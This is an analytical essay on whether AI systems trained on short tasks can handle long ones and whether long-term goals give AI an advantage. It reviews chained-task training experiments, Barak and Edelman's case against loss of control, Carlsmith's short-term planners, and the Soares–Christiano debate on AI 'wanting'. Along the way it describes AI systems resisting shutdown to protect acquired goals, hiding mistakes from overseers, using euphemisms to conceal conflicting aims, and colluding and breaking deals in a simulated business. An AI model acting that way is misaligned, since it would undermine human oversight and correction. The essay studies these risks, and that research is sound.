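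A common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When every attempt fails, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing. With 16 attempts at the 50-step version, the chance of at least one success is about 8%.

Barak and Edelman argue that if any step can lead to a dead end, the chance of receiving a useful signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps before the reward. They think game-playing systems such as AlphaZero avoided this problem partly because games have few legal moves and a program can return to an earlier position to try another. Neither is true in the real world, so they expect developers to build powerful systems by training on short objectives, even if those systems later make decisions over long periods. Their main example is predicting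 the next token. They note that a model may train on about a trillion tokens, while an average worker reads roughly two million in a year.

Their argument holds for a weak policy that starts from scratch, but it is much less convincing for a strong one. A policy that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the same 50-step task 61% of the time, so it often earns the end-of-task reward. Getting better at short steps therefore reduces the compute needed to train on long tasks. Software work also has the advantage that Barak and Edelman see in games. Developers can reset a program to a saved copy as often as they like, whereas a negotiation or a drug trial cannot be reset.

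Developers can also lengthen tasks gradually. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova et al., 2025) analyses a simplified setting in which each additional step requires its own skill. If a model trains directly on full-length tasks, the number of attempts needed per update grows exponentially with the number of steps. If training instead starts with one step and adds another only when the model has nearly mastered the current length, the number needed grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The result assumes that the model does not forget earlier steps while learning later ones.

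A third remedy is to reward partial success. *T1* (2026) describes a 122-billion-parameter model that learned by operating a real command line for more than 300 turns in a single task. Its developers started from a model they had already trained heavily for the work, and rewarded each attempt by how many of the task's automatic checks it passed. The trained model solved 27.9% of a benchmark of long command-line tasks, more than OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Leading companies rarely disclose how long their training episodes are, but T1 shows that episodes of several hundred actions are now practical.

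Agents first trained on short tasks still need informative rewards when they move to longer ones. In *SOLAR-RL* (2026), agents trained on single actions, then on longer tasks. With ordinary GRPO, their success rate on the longest tasks levelled off at about 58–60%. With rewards designed around the whole course of an attempt, it peaked at about 66%.

Training can have a long horizon even when rewards are dense. Developers who reward every check that the finished work passes, or who divide a final reward among the steps that seem to have contributed to it, still reinforce early actions for their later effects, whereas process-based training does not. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes both kinds of step-level signal as ways to address sparse rewards. The difference between them may matter little for capability, but it could be important for the link between training and goals.

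### What training on chains adds

Several experiments have tested whether practice on short problems is enough for solving long ones. Motwani and colleagues built chains of school mathematics problems in which the answer to one became a number in the next. For instance, a babysitter's earnings might set the price of a wallet in the second problem, and the money still needed for the wallet might set the length of a letter in the third. The model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, got a reward only if the final answer was right. They trained one copy on single problems, another on chains of five, and a third on a random mixture of lengths. A fourth followed a curriculum that started with single problems and moved up one length at a time to five. All four received the same amount of computation.

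| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| Random mixture of one to five | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

The original model solved 82.8% of single problems, so it should have solved 69% of pairs under the compounding formula, but it solved only 35%. Training on single problems raised accuracy on them by four points but barely improved accuracy on chains. Training only on the longest chains also failed, as expected from the argument about sparse rewards. The curriculum nearly tripled the original model's accuracy on chains of five, to 9.8%, still far below the 47% expected if errors were independent.

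Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, the original model scored 5.1%, training on single problems raised this to 6.9%, and the curriculum raised it to 10.5%. The curriculum also raised accuracy on propositional logic puzzles from 22.9% to 47.1%, while single-problem training lowered it to 12.4%. Geometry got slightly worse under the curriculum. In a separate test, Motwani and colleagues found that training sets weighted towards short chains could, with more computation, give nearly the same accuracy as evenly divided ones, which means that long examples can be fairly scarce.

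*R-HORIZON* (2025) used harder problems and models that reason at length. Across 25 models, accuracy fell as the researchers linked more problems together, often by more than compounding errors would predict. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from the 2025 AIME but only 24.6% of chains of five, compared with about 51% expected if errors were independent. Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 69.2% of chains of five from the 2024 AIME, close to the 72% expected on the same assumption, but only 29.2% of those from the 2025 AIME, compared with an expected 67%.

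The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on single problems, on pairs or on chains of four, rewarding only the final answer. Their most demanding test joined eight problems from MATH500, a mathematics benchmark. Before this training, the model solved 11.8% of these chains. It solved 8.4% after training on single problems, 21.4% after training on pairs and 50.6% after training on chains of four. Accuracy on single MATH500 problems was about 95% after all three kinds of training, so the difference came almost entirely from how well the model handled chains. The improvement from training on chains of four therefore extended to chains twice as long.

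The failures suggest that much of this skill is mundane. As chains grew, models often stopped before reaching the last problem, and they spent too much of their reasoning on the early ones. They seldom went back to check an earlier answer. Most errors still occurred within individual problems, with comparatively few in passing a result from one to the next. After training on chains, the *R-HORIZON* model wrote shorter answers, spread its effort more evenly and looked back further. These habits don't require elaborate planning, but a model trained on only one problem at a time has no chance to learn them.

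*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, September 2026) provides the most controlled comparison. It used operations on data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information. In a single-skill task, a model might insert the number 4 at a given place in a list. In a chained task, it would make an insertion, a deletion and another insertion, then give the final list. One copy of Qwen3-4B trained only on single operations and another only on chains. Both trained for the same number of steps and were rewarded only for a correct final answer. The training problems were between 5 and 10 units long, and the test problems went up to 30.

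Training on single operations improved performance only marginally on chains that repeated one operation. It gave little or no improvement on chains that alternated insertions and deletions, and models from two other families showed the same result. Training on chains improved performance on chains and largely preserved or improved performance on single operations. The gap between the two kinds of training was widest when a task branched into separate calculations and then combined their results. On longer tasks of this kind, the model trained on single operations had close to zero accuracy, although it performed the individual operations almost perfectly. Accuracy still fell steeply as the branching tasks grew when the model was trained on chains.

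A chained example contains several operations, so equal numbers of training steps gave the chain-trained model more practice. This extra practice cannot explain the branching result, because the model trained on single operations had hardly anything left to learn about them. He et al. offer a mathematical account, showing that the chance of failing a chain is at most C × ε, where ε is the error rate on single-skill training examples and C measures how poorly those examples cover the situations that arise mid-chain. For a chain of T steps, C is usually at least T, and it is much larger when the chain leads to situations that single-skill practice rarely includes. Transfer from chains to single skills is easier, because a model that completes chains correctly must usually get their first steps right.

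He and colleagues also ran a small pilot on requests that call software tools and found the same one-way transfer. The harder requests needed several calls at once, so the pilot tested combination more than length.

### How much of the capability claim survives

The strongest form of the capability claim is that an agent must train on episodes as long as the tasks it will perform. The evidence goes against this. Training on chains of four prepared a model for chains of eight, and a better harness lets a model complete longer tasks with no further training. Outcome-based training also improved capability without any project-length episodes. Reasoning models learned largely from rewards on self-contained problems, and they can carry out far longer sequences than models that answer immediately.

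The evidence better supports a weaker version of this claim, that some training must cover several dependent pieces of work. Training on short tasks supplies knowledge and accuracy on each step, and that accuracy makes training on longer episodes practical. But in the experiments with small models, it did not reliably teach them to carry results forward, switch between skills or divide their effort across a whole task. They learned those abilities from episodes of two to ten linked steps, which are still very short compared with a working week. Larger models may learn more of these abilities from ordinary text or varied short tasks, as Qwen3-235B-Thinking's nearly independent errors on one set of problems suggest.

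These results also don't establish that the longer episodes need rewards based on outcomes. Motwani and colleagues, *R-HORIZON* and the main experiment by He and colleagues all compare outcome rewards on short tasks with outcome rewards on longer ones. None tests process-based training on long tasks, which is what a developer who wanted to avoid long training horizons would use. The nearest test is a further experiment by He and colleagues, in which a model learned to imitate correct worked solutions to chained tasks. It did well at the lengths it had trained on but much worse on longer problems, which the model trained on final answers handled better. This is some evidence for outcome rewards, but imitating a fixed solution gives a model no feedback on its own mistakes, whereas process-based training with a judge assessing each step would.

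## Whether long-term goals give an AI system an advantage

Even if developers can train capable agents on short episodes, they might want agents with long-term goals, because such agents might do better in business, politics or war. In 2022 Barak and Edelman argued that the advantage would be small. They were disputing the loss-of-control scenario, in which AI systems pursuing their own ends overpower humanity. Their main argument was that an AI with long-term goals would have to defeat people who have powerful AI tools of their own.

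### Who competes with whom

Barak and Edelman grant that AI systems will one day far outperform today's humans in many fields, but argue that loss of control depends on two further hypotheses. One is that some powerful AI has long-term goals. The other is that in several key domains *only* AIs with long-term goals are powerful, so that a country or company using only short-term systems would fall far behind. They think the second is necessary because a hostile AI would by then face people who use short-term AIs to write software, find security flaws and monitor other AIs.

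Under one definition, a system has a goal if that goal is the simplest explanation of its past actions. The goal is long-term if it requires planning over long periods and around many other agents, on the scale of taking over the world. Maximising next week's return on stocks is a short-term goal, while raising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term one. This definition of a long-term goal combines a long goal horizon with a long planning horizon.

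They compare Newton with Archimedes to show that individual brilliance matters less than the resources of a whole society. In their view, Newton achieved more because he lived later and could build on other people's work. But they acknowledge that a long-term AI could use the same short-term tools as people. It could also run many copies of itself. The comparison also assumes that people's tools do what people want. If the short-term AIs hide their mistakes, or if people cannot specify what they want defended, people are in a weaker position than the comparison suggests.

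### How far ahead intelligence can see

Barak and Edelman first support their argument with a sketched curve of prediction error. Error rises with the forecast horizon until it levels off at the error of a simple rule of thumb, such as assuming average weather. Sophisticated models predict much better than simple ones at medium horizons, but extra intelligence doesn't help once the curve has leveled off.

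A textbook chaotic system shows why the returns shrink. A small initial error δ grows to about δe^(λt) after time t, where λ measures how fast similar starting points diverge. If a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches Δ, it remains useful for a time

T = ln(Δ/δ) / λ

If errors double every two days, each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of measuring the starting point extends the forecast by about 6.6 days. Barak and Edelman claim that companies and countries are similarly sensitive to small changes, not that they meet the formal definition of chaos.

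AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) draws the related conclusion that no amount of intelligence can make some predictions reliable, possibly including some about human brains. This counts against stories in which an AI says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that ends in catastrophe.

Most plans do not need that kind of foresight. A company that accumulates cash, skilled staff and better technology will probably be stronger in ten years, whatever happens in between. Technology and economic output have also kept growing for long periods, whereas weather fluctuates around an average. Knowing that better technology helps is different from knowing which technology to build. This weakens a possible defense of the curve, that people can exploit such simple trends as well as an AI can. An agent can also revise its plan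 as events unfold, so it does not have to predict them all at the start.

The curve also has no scale. Nobody knows where it levels off in business or politics, or how close people already are to the best possible performance in those fields. The argument works only if they are fairly close.

Barak and Edelman use weather forecasting as an example. Technological advances have made forecasts much more accurate, but accuracy still falls sharply for more distant dates, and heavy computation helps most with forecasts days to weeks ahead. The improvement counts partly against their argument, since better tools can extend the range of useful forecasts. But people got this benefit by consulting tools that have no long-term goals.

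They also cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to focus on moderately difficult questions. Forecasters can answer the easiest questions nearly as well with simple rules of thumb as with hard work, and even elaborate statistical models do no better than chance on the hardest. An AI system would presumably gain most in the middle range too. But that range might be wider for an AI than for people, and it is unclear from Tetlock's advice how much of business or political strategy falls within it.

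### The Swedish test scores

As their second piece of evidence, Barak and Edelman cite a table from Dal Bó and colleagues of Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. They argue that if the ability to process information were crucial to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average, but leaders don't come from that group.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
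|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors outscore the heads of large firms, who earn three times as much. But chief executives' scores rise with firm size, as one would expect if ability mattered more in bigger jobs. The scale runs only from 1 to 9, so no group could average three standard deviations above the mean, although chief executives also score well below 9.

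Ability could also matter a lot even if the average score is modest. Suppose that success depends equally on 12 unrelated traits, one of which the army test measures, and that firms hire people who are three standard deviations above average on the combination. These people would average only about 0.87 standard deviations (3/√12) above the mean on the test, almost exactly the figure for the heads of large firms. The number 12 is arbitrary, but people selected for several traits will average lower on each one than people selected for that trait alone. An AI system might be exceptional on many of these traits at once.

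Barak and Edelman consider whether companies would do better with smarter chief executives. They think it unlikely, because firms that pay their chief executives so much would presumably have started hiring smarter ones. Even if they are right, this is weak support for the argument, because a comparison within the human range cannot show how much a planner far outside it would gain.

### An adviser or a chief executive

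Barak and Edelman next imagine two ways of using AI to run a company. In the first, an AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and explains how each would improve a measure that people understand. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. People decide and judge the result. In the second, an AI chief executive chooses a whole strategy that has no short justification and works only if the company follows it to the end. Such a strategy resembles a queen sacrifice in chess, where the only explanation may be an enormous tree of moves and replies.

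They see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they doubt that a sensible board would follow one blindly. They cannot rule out an AI with superhuman business intuition, but they suggest that great executives' gut feelings are often about which measure to prioritise, such as growth over profit, a kind of choice people can understand.

A third possibility is that a firm might hand control to an AI with ordinary plans because it works faster and costs less than a human manager. Reviewing every proposal takes time, so a competitor that skips the review can act sooner. Most firms would probably delegate even if the advantage were only equivalent to having 50% more computing power. Widespread delegation would leave fewer people in a position to oppose AIs with long-term goals, though it would not prove that only such AIs can be powerful.

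In a footnote to their essay, Barak and Edelman use chess to illustrate how a human partner can become unnecessary. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would add nothing. People may keep their role in business for longer than in chess, because customers, investors and governments have to trust a company and may trust one more if people run it.

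Several recent tests put AI systems in charge of simulated businesses. In *CEO-BENCH* (2026), an agent sets prices, marketing and budgets for a fictional company, using programs it writes to analyse the company's databases. The best agents forecast customer losses and future cash under different scenarios. Yet only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than their initial $1 million, and a set of fixed rules beat every model tested.

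A simple rule beat sophisticated planners, as Barak and Edelman's curve predicts at long range. But whoever wrote the rule may have known how the simulation worked. The result also shows that the agents could have made more money with better decisions. Their failure to do so looks more like a lack of skill than a limit on what skill can achieve.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The agent must handle dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In a chart from AI Engineer (2026), a run takes about 2,000 turns, while the other agent benchmarks take 175 or fewer. When Andon Labs, which created the test, launched this version, it calculated that a good strategy could make a little over $60,000 in a year, far more than any model made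 at the time.

The rankings do not simply follow general ability. In the mid-2026 results that AI Engineer shows, Claude Opus 4.7 finished first, ahead of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and GPT-5.5, which overtook a version of Claude Fable 5 late in the year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a later test in which three models ran competing machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, but this figure cannot be compared with the single-agent scores because the models were competing.

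AI agents have found real businesses harder to run than simulated ones. Futurism recounts an experiment at a newspaper's offices, where one AI agent ran a kiosk and another was its chief executive. They started with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. A little over half a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 did much better in simulation. But 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) still lists complex real-world work as a key gap, citing tests that include a real café and shop managed by AI. AI systems show a similar weakness on METR's tasks that call for judgment.

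These tests support Barak and Edelman's view that AI engineers would arrive before good AI chief executives. They provide less support for the view that AI chief executives will never have much advantage, because the agents still made mistakes that a better manager would avoid. None of the tests compares an AI running a company alone with a person running it with AI advice, which is the comparison the argument depends on.

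### Extracting short-term modules

If systems with long-term goals did turn out to be more powerful, Barak and Edelman suggest that people might extract the useful parts without the goals. Researchers can already identify some of the internal representations that a neural network has learned. Barak and Edelman also mention Stockfish, a chess program that adopted ideas from AlphaZero and whose later versions beat programs trained by reinforcement learning. They argue, too, that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates can now learn quantum mechanics, even though discovering it took scientific revolutions.

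The chess example is weak evidence that developers can extract useful modules from a system with long-term goals. Stockfish's developers borrowed ideas rather than removing a working module from such a system. AlphaZero also had no long-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition, which counts winning a chess game as a short-term goal. Extraction remains a research hope. Developers would not need it if they trained powerful systems on short objectives from the start, which Barak and Edelman expect partly because rewards that arrive late are sparse.

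The point about checking is stronger because it applies to any system that can explain its work. A company could use a discovery made by an AI with long-term goals without giving the AI control, provided someone can check the discovery, which is harder for a business strategy than for a proof.

### Advantages that do not depend on foresight

A reader commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI could be dangerous if elaborate strategy gave it a large advantage in just one domain. To rule out the danger, Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such domain exists. Their hypothesis requires dominance in "several key domains", which may be too demanding if one domain, such as weapons design, could decide a conflict. But an advantage in one domain is not always decisive, because opponents can defend themselves in others.

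Another reader disputed the claim that scientists and engineers work towards short-term goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a possible proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anyone could tell whether it would work. Grigori Perelman eventually turned the outline into a proof. Good software engineers also design early parts of a program for needs that arise much later. Barak and Edelman could answer that such projects produce papers and working code that people can judge along the way. But judging each paper is different from judging whether the whole project is worth pursuing. If the second judgment requires thinking far ahead, their short-term category excludes some of the most valuable technical work.

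Speed and scale create a more serious difficulty. An AI system that does a month's work in an hour gains an advantage even if it never plans more than a week ahead. It could pursue a long-term goal through a series of short plans in fields where Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel, such as hacking. Such a system would combine a long goal horizon with a short planning horizon. The error curve limits how well it can predict the future, but not its goals or how quickly it can act.

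Barak and Edelman answer that defenders would have fast AI tools too, which could help people make much wider use of formally verified software, meaning software mathematically proven to meet its specification. This is plausible for some computer systems, although a proof does not cover flaws in the hardware or the specification. It is much less plausible for biological attacks, because nobody can prove that a defence against disease is complete. The competition argument therefore depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in each field.

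### Long-range plans from systems with short-term goals

Barak and Edelman try to show that elaborate long-term planning is not worth much. Carlsmith (2023) argues that even if such planning is very valuable, useful systems do not need long-term goals, because a system that cares only about immediate reward can still produce plans for the distant future.

Carlsmith gives the example of a person who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but does not know how. The person asks an AI for a plan, then for further steps as circumstances change. The AI cares only about the reward it gets for each suggestion. If the person can recognise good steps without being able to think of them, and the AI is not powerful enough to seize control of the reward, its best way to earn the reward is to suggest steps that actually lead to the billion dollars. Its planning horizon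 is then more than a year, but its goal horizon ends with the next reward. Carlsmith suggests thinking of such an AI as a succession of separate agents, each concerned with a very short period.

If the person is a poor judge of plans, the AI may learn to suggest ones that sound convincing but fail. Carlsmith points out that these are still different from plans designed to help an AI take over.

He applies the same reasoning to safety research. Much of it involves writing papers, running fairly short experiments, finding bugs and attacking systems to test their security. People with AI help can assess much of this work quickly, so it does not seem to require AIs with especially long-term goals. He also expects the critical period for this research to be worryingly short in calendar time. People could reason for themselves about long-term side effects, such as whether a proposal might poison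 drinking water a century from now.

Some researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, doubt that this is enough. They think safety may require a huge project, such as building steerable nanotechnology, that people can neither carry out nor supervise. Carlsmith gives this concern some weight, but he rejects the inference that if people cannot do a task, only an AI with long-term goals can, because people can often check work they could not have produced.

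His argument fits well with Barak and Edelman's. People can get a long-range plan from an AI with short-term goals if they can judge the plan, and Barak and Edelman doubt that a plan nobody can judge in advance will work much better than a simpler one. An AI with long-term goals therefore has a clear strategic advantage only where a plan is both highly effective and impossible to check before it succeeds. AlphaGo's Move 37 came close to an example of this in Go. The simulated-business tests have not yet produced a comparable example, which is unsurprising because the agents in them lose to fixed rules.

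Carlsmith thinks people may well train AIs with long-term goals even where short-term goals would be enough. A short-term planner may be easy to convert into a long-term one, and training for long-term goals directly may work better. Developers may also fail to control which goals their systems acquire. And they already want AIs to care about some distant effects. For example, they want a model trained on brief conversations to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb will not go off for ten years.

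## Whether completing long tasks requires goals of one's own

In his billion-dollar example, Carlsmith assumes that an AI system can steer towards a distant outcome without having that outcome as its own goal. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that this stays possible as tasks get harder. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) argued that any system able to finish long, difficult tasks will behave as if it wants things, whether or not its developers intended this. AI safety researchers Paul Christiano, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo debated the argument in the comments on his LessWrong post.

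### Why Soares ties long tasks to wanting

In 2023 some people took the fact that language models did not seem to want much as evidence against older warnings about AI agents, and asked when those who had expected agents would change their minds. Soares answered that the same models were also bad at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects or writing a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing, and that the two observations were more or less the same fact. He thought it would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise, if AI systems got good at long tasks without coming to want more.

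Soares argues that long tasks take place in a world that is large, mostly out of sight and full of surprises, so something will go wrong that nobody foresaw. A system that switches to a new target each time this happens will not reach its original one. To succeed reliably, it has to repeatedly work out what went wrong, find a way round and return to the same target. Seen from outside, it brings about one particular outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This behaviour is all that Soares means by wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and he makes no claim about feelings. Nobody says that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to say so of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

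In an earlier comment, which a reader quoted in the thread, Soares argued that an AI can't avoid all this by writing out a complete plan at the start for people or simple machines to carry out, because such a plan would be too big. For example, a plan for thirty biology experiments in a row with three possible results each (illustrative numbers) has to provide for 3³⁰ sequences of results, about 206 trillion. Wherever a result is surprising, the plan also has to contain the new theory that a scientist would have formed in response. A scientist who thinks as the results come in has only thirty of them to digest. Rules of thumb reduce the number of sequences to consider, as they do in chess, but someone still has to judge which rule fits the situation.

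So an AI asked for a full plan may be useless because it finds none or runs out of memory and time. Otherwise, it must either propose a plan in which some other reasoner does the thinking, or ask for observations as they arrive and return one action at a time. Either way, people rely on the aims of whatever does the reasoning. Soares allowed that there may be exceptions, and that very fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer.

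He then makes a second claim, for which he admits giving even less argument. A system has to pursue some target persistently, but it need not be the one its developers trained it on or the one a user asks for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they ended up wanting things like good meals and friends who admired them. Pursuing these used to lead to descendants, but birth control weakened that link. An AI could likewise acquire various aims that merely coincided with success in training, and people who later tried to shut it down would be an obstacle to those aims. Most of the danger in the argument comes from this second claim, because a system that pursued only its assigned task and stopped when told to could be very persistent without threatening anyone.

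### Christiano's test

Christiano considered a system that is good at working out which action would produce the most of some quantity X, and asked what would happen if a user switched the question to Y. If the system does equally well, it has a general skill at predicting the effects of actions, and the user decides where to apply it. Language models already worked this way in 2023. When asked how to achieve a goal despite an obstacle, they suggested ways around it, and when people connected them to tools, they often achieved the goal.

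By Soares's definition, such a model wants X when the prompt asks for X, and Y when the next prompt asks for Y. Christiano accepted the definition but disagreed with what Soares concluded from it. Arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control what an AI wants, or to test for it. He thought Soares's argument was persuasive mostly because it used "want" in two senses. An AI that completes a long task "wants" to complete it by definition, but the claim that an AI which wants something will undermine tests and safety measures is a substantive one, and it concerns a system whose aims persist when people try to change them.

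Christiano did expect more powerful systems to be more likely to have such aims, but he thought this tendency grows with general competence and has little to do with task length. In his view, a system that earns high reward across many different situations is likely to want reward itself, or something that consistently accompanied reward during training. It might also want something that earning reward helped it get. If he is right, training a very competent system only on short tasks would not prevent it from acquiring a persistent goal.

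He also thought Soares's view should yield predictions. AI systems were already getting better at longer tasks, so if they still did not seem to want things, that was evidence against the link. He asked Soares to name a task that AI systems would be unable to do until they had wants, and suspected the answer would be something as remote as going to the moon. The foreshadowing example did not impress him, because a writer can decide what will happen, note it down and then plant the hints.

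Another reader objected to Soares's claim that a chess program shows a small amount of wanting because it can win however its opponent moves. The program plans many moves ahead, but its target exists only inside the game. If someone turns over the board or refuses to move its pieces, it does nothing to stop them. The example suggests that wanting depends more on the variety of obstacles a system can handle than on the number of steps it takes. A long task in a messy world usually involves both, so task length can look like the cause.

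### Rating six months of work by the hour

Greenblatt accepted that plans for a chaotic world need revising, but asked why people could not just consult the reasoner at each point. He imagined training an AI to accomplish objectives over six months, or about a thousand hours of full-time work. In this form of process-based training, a human reviews one hour of the AI's work and rates it by how much it seems to help with the long-term objective. The AI would then be more likely to want to do things that the human will think helpful, which it can achieve within the hour, than to want the six-month outcome itself.

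Greenblatt expected the ratings to differ from what would best achieve the objective, in ways that make danger less likely. As in other process-based training, steps that make no sense in advance would not be rewarded. He conceded that it is consistent to believe that systems seeking local approval will never achieve long-term outcomes without an immense loss of performance. He thought it was unclear whether this was true, and it is still unclear because the experiments on chained tasks did not test this kind of training.

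Greenblatt also pointed to companies, which achieve long-term goals although many of their employees care only about the near future. A reader replied that these employees still want things, since they want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own bosses. Greenblatt agreed, but doubted that any of these wants had to be long-term, and added that how far ahead they reach seems to matter a lot for danger. An employee who cares only about Friday's review may pad this week's figures, but has little use for allies on the board. One who hopes to control the company in ten years has reason to gather allies, and to behave well until those allies are useful. Both may be equally persistent in their current work. They differ in goal horizon, and a company can complete very long tasks with employees of the first kind.

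The example works only if the human can tell which hours of work are helping. Soares had anticipated this in his earlier comment, where he wrote that if an AI must choose each action itself and nobody can understand the actions, calling it an adviser only reassures people. A rater can judge an hour of ordinary programming fairly easily, but may struggle to judge an hour of research in a field where the AI knows far more than the rater does.

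### Kokotajlo's defence

Kokotajlo thought that the critics were adding a condition to the word "want". In his view, wanting comes in degrees, and language models already had some of it when developers trained and prompted them suitably and placed them in software that kept them working on a task. He expected later systems to have more. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, also treats wanting as a matter of degree. Its page *The Road to Wanting* puts a thermostat near the bottom of the scale. It holds a room near one temperature under quite varied conditions, but it does not predict consequences, search through possible actions or learn from what happens.

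Kokotajlo wanted to keep the question of control out of the definition of wanting. An AI that wanted only what its prompt asked for would be "super safe", he wrote, but it would still want something. He thought people should first establish that ability on long tasks goes with wanting, and then argue about whether they will be able to see and direct what future systems want. He said that he and Soares both thought humanity would be in pretty good shape if AI systems kept thinking in a form people could read and trust. His own research concerned what happens when they stop doing so, for example when a model uses euphemisms while considering whether its aims conflict with its developers'.

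Greenblatt answered that this was a weaker thesis than the one Soares had published. If people build the steering out of prompts and ordinary software, the system can pursue a long-term outcome while the language model inside it, the part nobody understands, has no such goal. That contradicts the claim that ability on long tasks and wanting are the same fact. One critic suggested replacing the post with a simple warning that AI agents already pursue goals, and would become scarier as they got more competent if those goals conflicted with ours. Kokotajlo said this was almost exactly the pitch he was already giving. Kokotajlo's defence preserves the correlation between wanting and ability on long tasks, but how alarming that correlation is then depends mostly on whether people can control the wants, which cannot be determined from task length.

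Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, came to a similar view when he reviewed the post for LessWrong. He thought its useful point was that AI's inability to found and run a company, which investors complain about, is also what reassures people worried about AI, so solving the investors' problem removes the reassurance. But he did not think the post showed that disaster follows. An AI might also want to act with integrity, and want this more than it wants to reach its other goals. Developers might be able to give it a drive that does not extend to betrayal. Or people could keep humans in the loop and decline to build systems that complete long tasks autonomously, although commercial pressure works against this.

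### Four claims in one word

The participants often disagreed because "the AI wants things" has at least four meanings, and an AI system can fit one but not the next.

| Claim | Example | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system steers | A company finishes a six-month project using a language model, a task list and hourly human reviews | The model may only answer one question at a time |
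| The model steers | A coding agent keeps finding ways round failures for hundreds of turns | A new prompt may give it a completely different target |
| The model has a stable goal across situations | A model seeks a high score on whatever task it receives | It may not care about anything after the score arrives |
| The goal is long-term | A model tries to maximise gold coins over all time | Nothing that the danger claim requires |

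Soares's argument is very strong for the whole system. If a project gets finished despite repeated disruptions, something must have kept correcting its course. The argument is weaker for the model alone, because people and software can do some of the correcting. A reader compared the model to a calculator inside a larger machine. The machine may pursue an outcome in the world even though the calculator only turns inputs into outputs. People can then look for the machine's goal in the prompts and the task list, where they can read and change it, though this does not make the machine safe.

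The argument gives much less support to the claim that the model has a stable goal across situations. An agent has to keep a target for as long as the job lasts, but finishing the job doesn't require it to have the same target tomorrow. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so a task that takes a person a day may require a target that lasts an hour or two. One reader noted that many human wants are temporary too. In a healthy economy, a business making apple pies forms when pies are profitable and dissolves when they are not, without fighting for its survival. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, an essay that takes Christiano's side, describes current AI as having "responsive agency", which operates when someone gives the system a prompt or a role. According to the essay, training selects for performance on tasks, not for a system's own survival. Soares would reply that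 a system could resist a shutdown without having been selected for survival, if it has a goal that the shutdown would frustrate. But this assumes the stable goal in dispute.

The danger claim is mainly about long-term goals, and a stable goal need not be long-term. A model whose goal is reward in every situation has a stable goal, but that goal may not extend beyond the current episode. Completing long tasks requires persistent steering somewhere in the system, but neither Soares nor Kokotajlo shows that it requires the model to have a long-term goal.

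Researchers also lack a good way to tell which of the four they are looking at. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI systems. In its case study, a language model had to navigate a grid to a goal square. The researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones and also examined its internal representations, because they think behaviour alone is not enough to identify goals. Even if these methods fully identified a model's goals on the grid, they would not show whether it has any goals outside it.

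### The predictions, seen from late 2026

One reader of Soares's post gave 70% odds that by December 1, 2025, AI systems could write novels that blinded judges would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. If they could, he was 85% confident that systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it, but he said he did not know how to define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept. Another reader replied that the definition was almost the whole disagreement and that finding one might need substantial scientific progress. Without an agreed definition, a verdict on the novels would have settled little.

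His further prediction, that most real-world agency would come from the software around the model rather than the model itself, has held up less well. Better harnesses lengthen the tasks that agents can complete, but developers now also train models directly over hundreds of actions. This training also affects Greenblatt's argument that language-model agents were unlikely to have hidden goals because people designed their steering by hand and could read their reasoning. He said this would no longer hold if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning and most of the agents' power came from it. One reader told him that developers surely would do a lot of it, because the gains would be too tempting. They have since done so, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of the agents' power comes from it.

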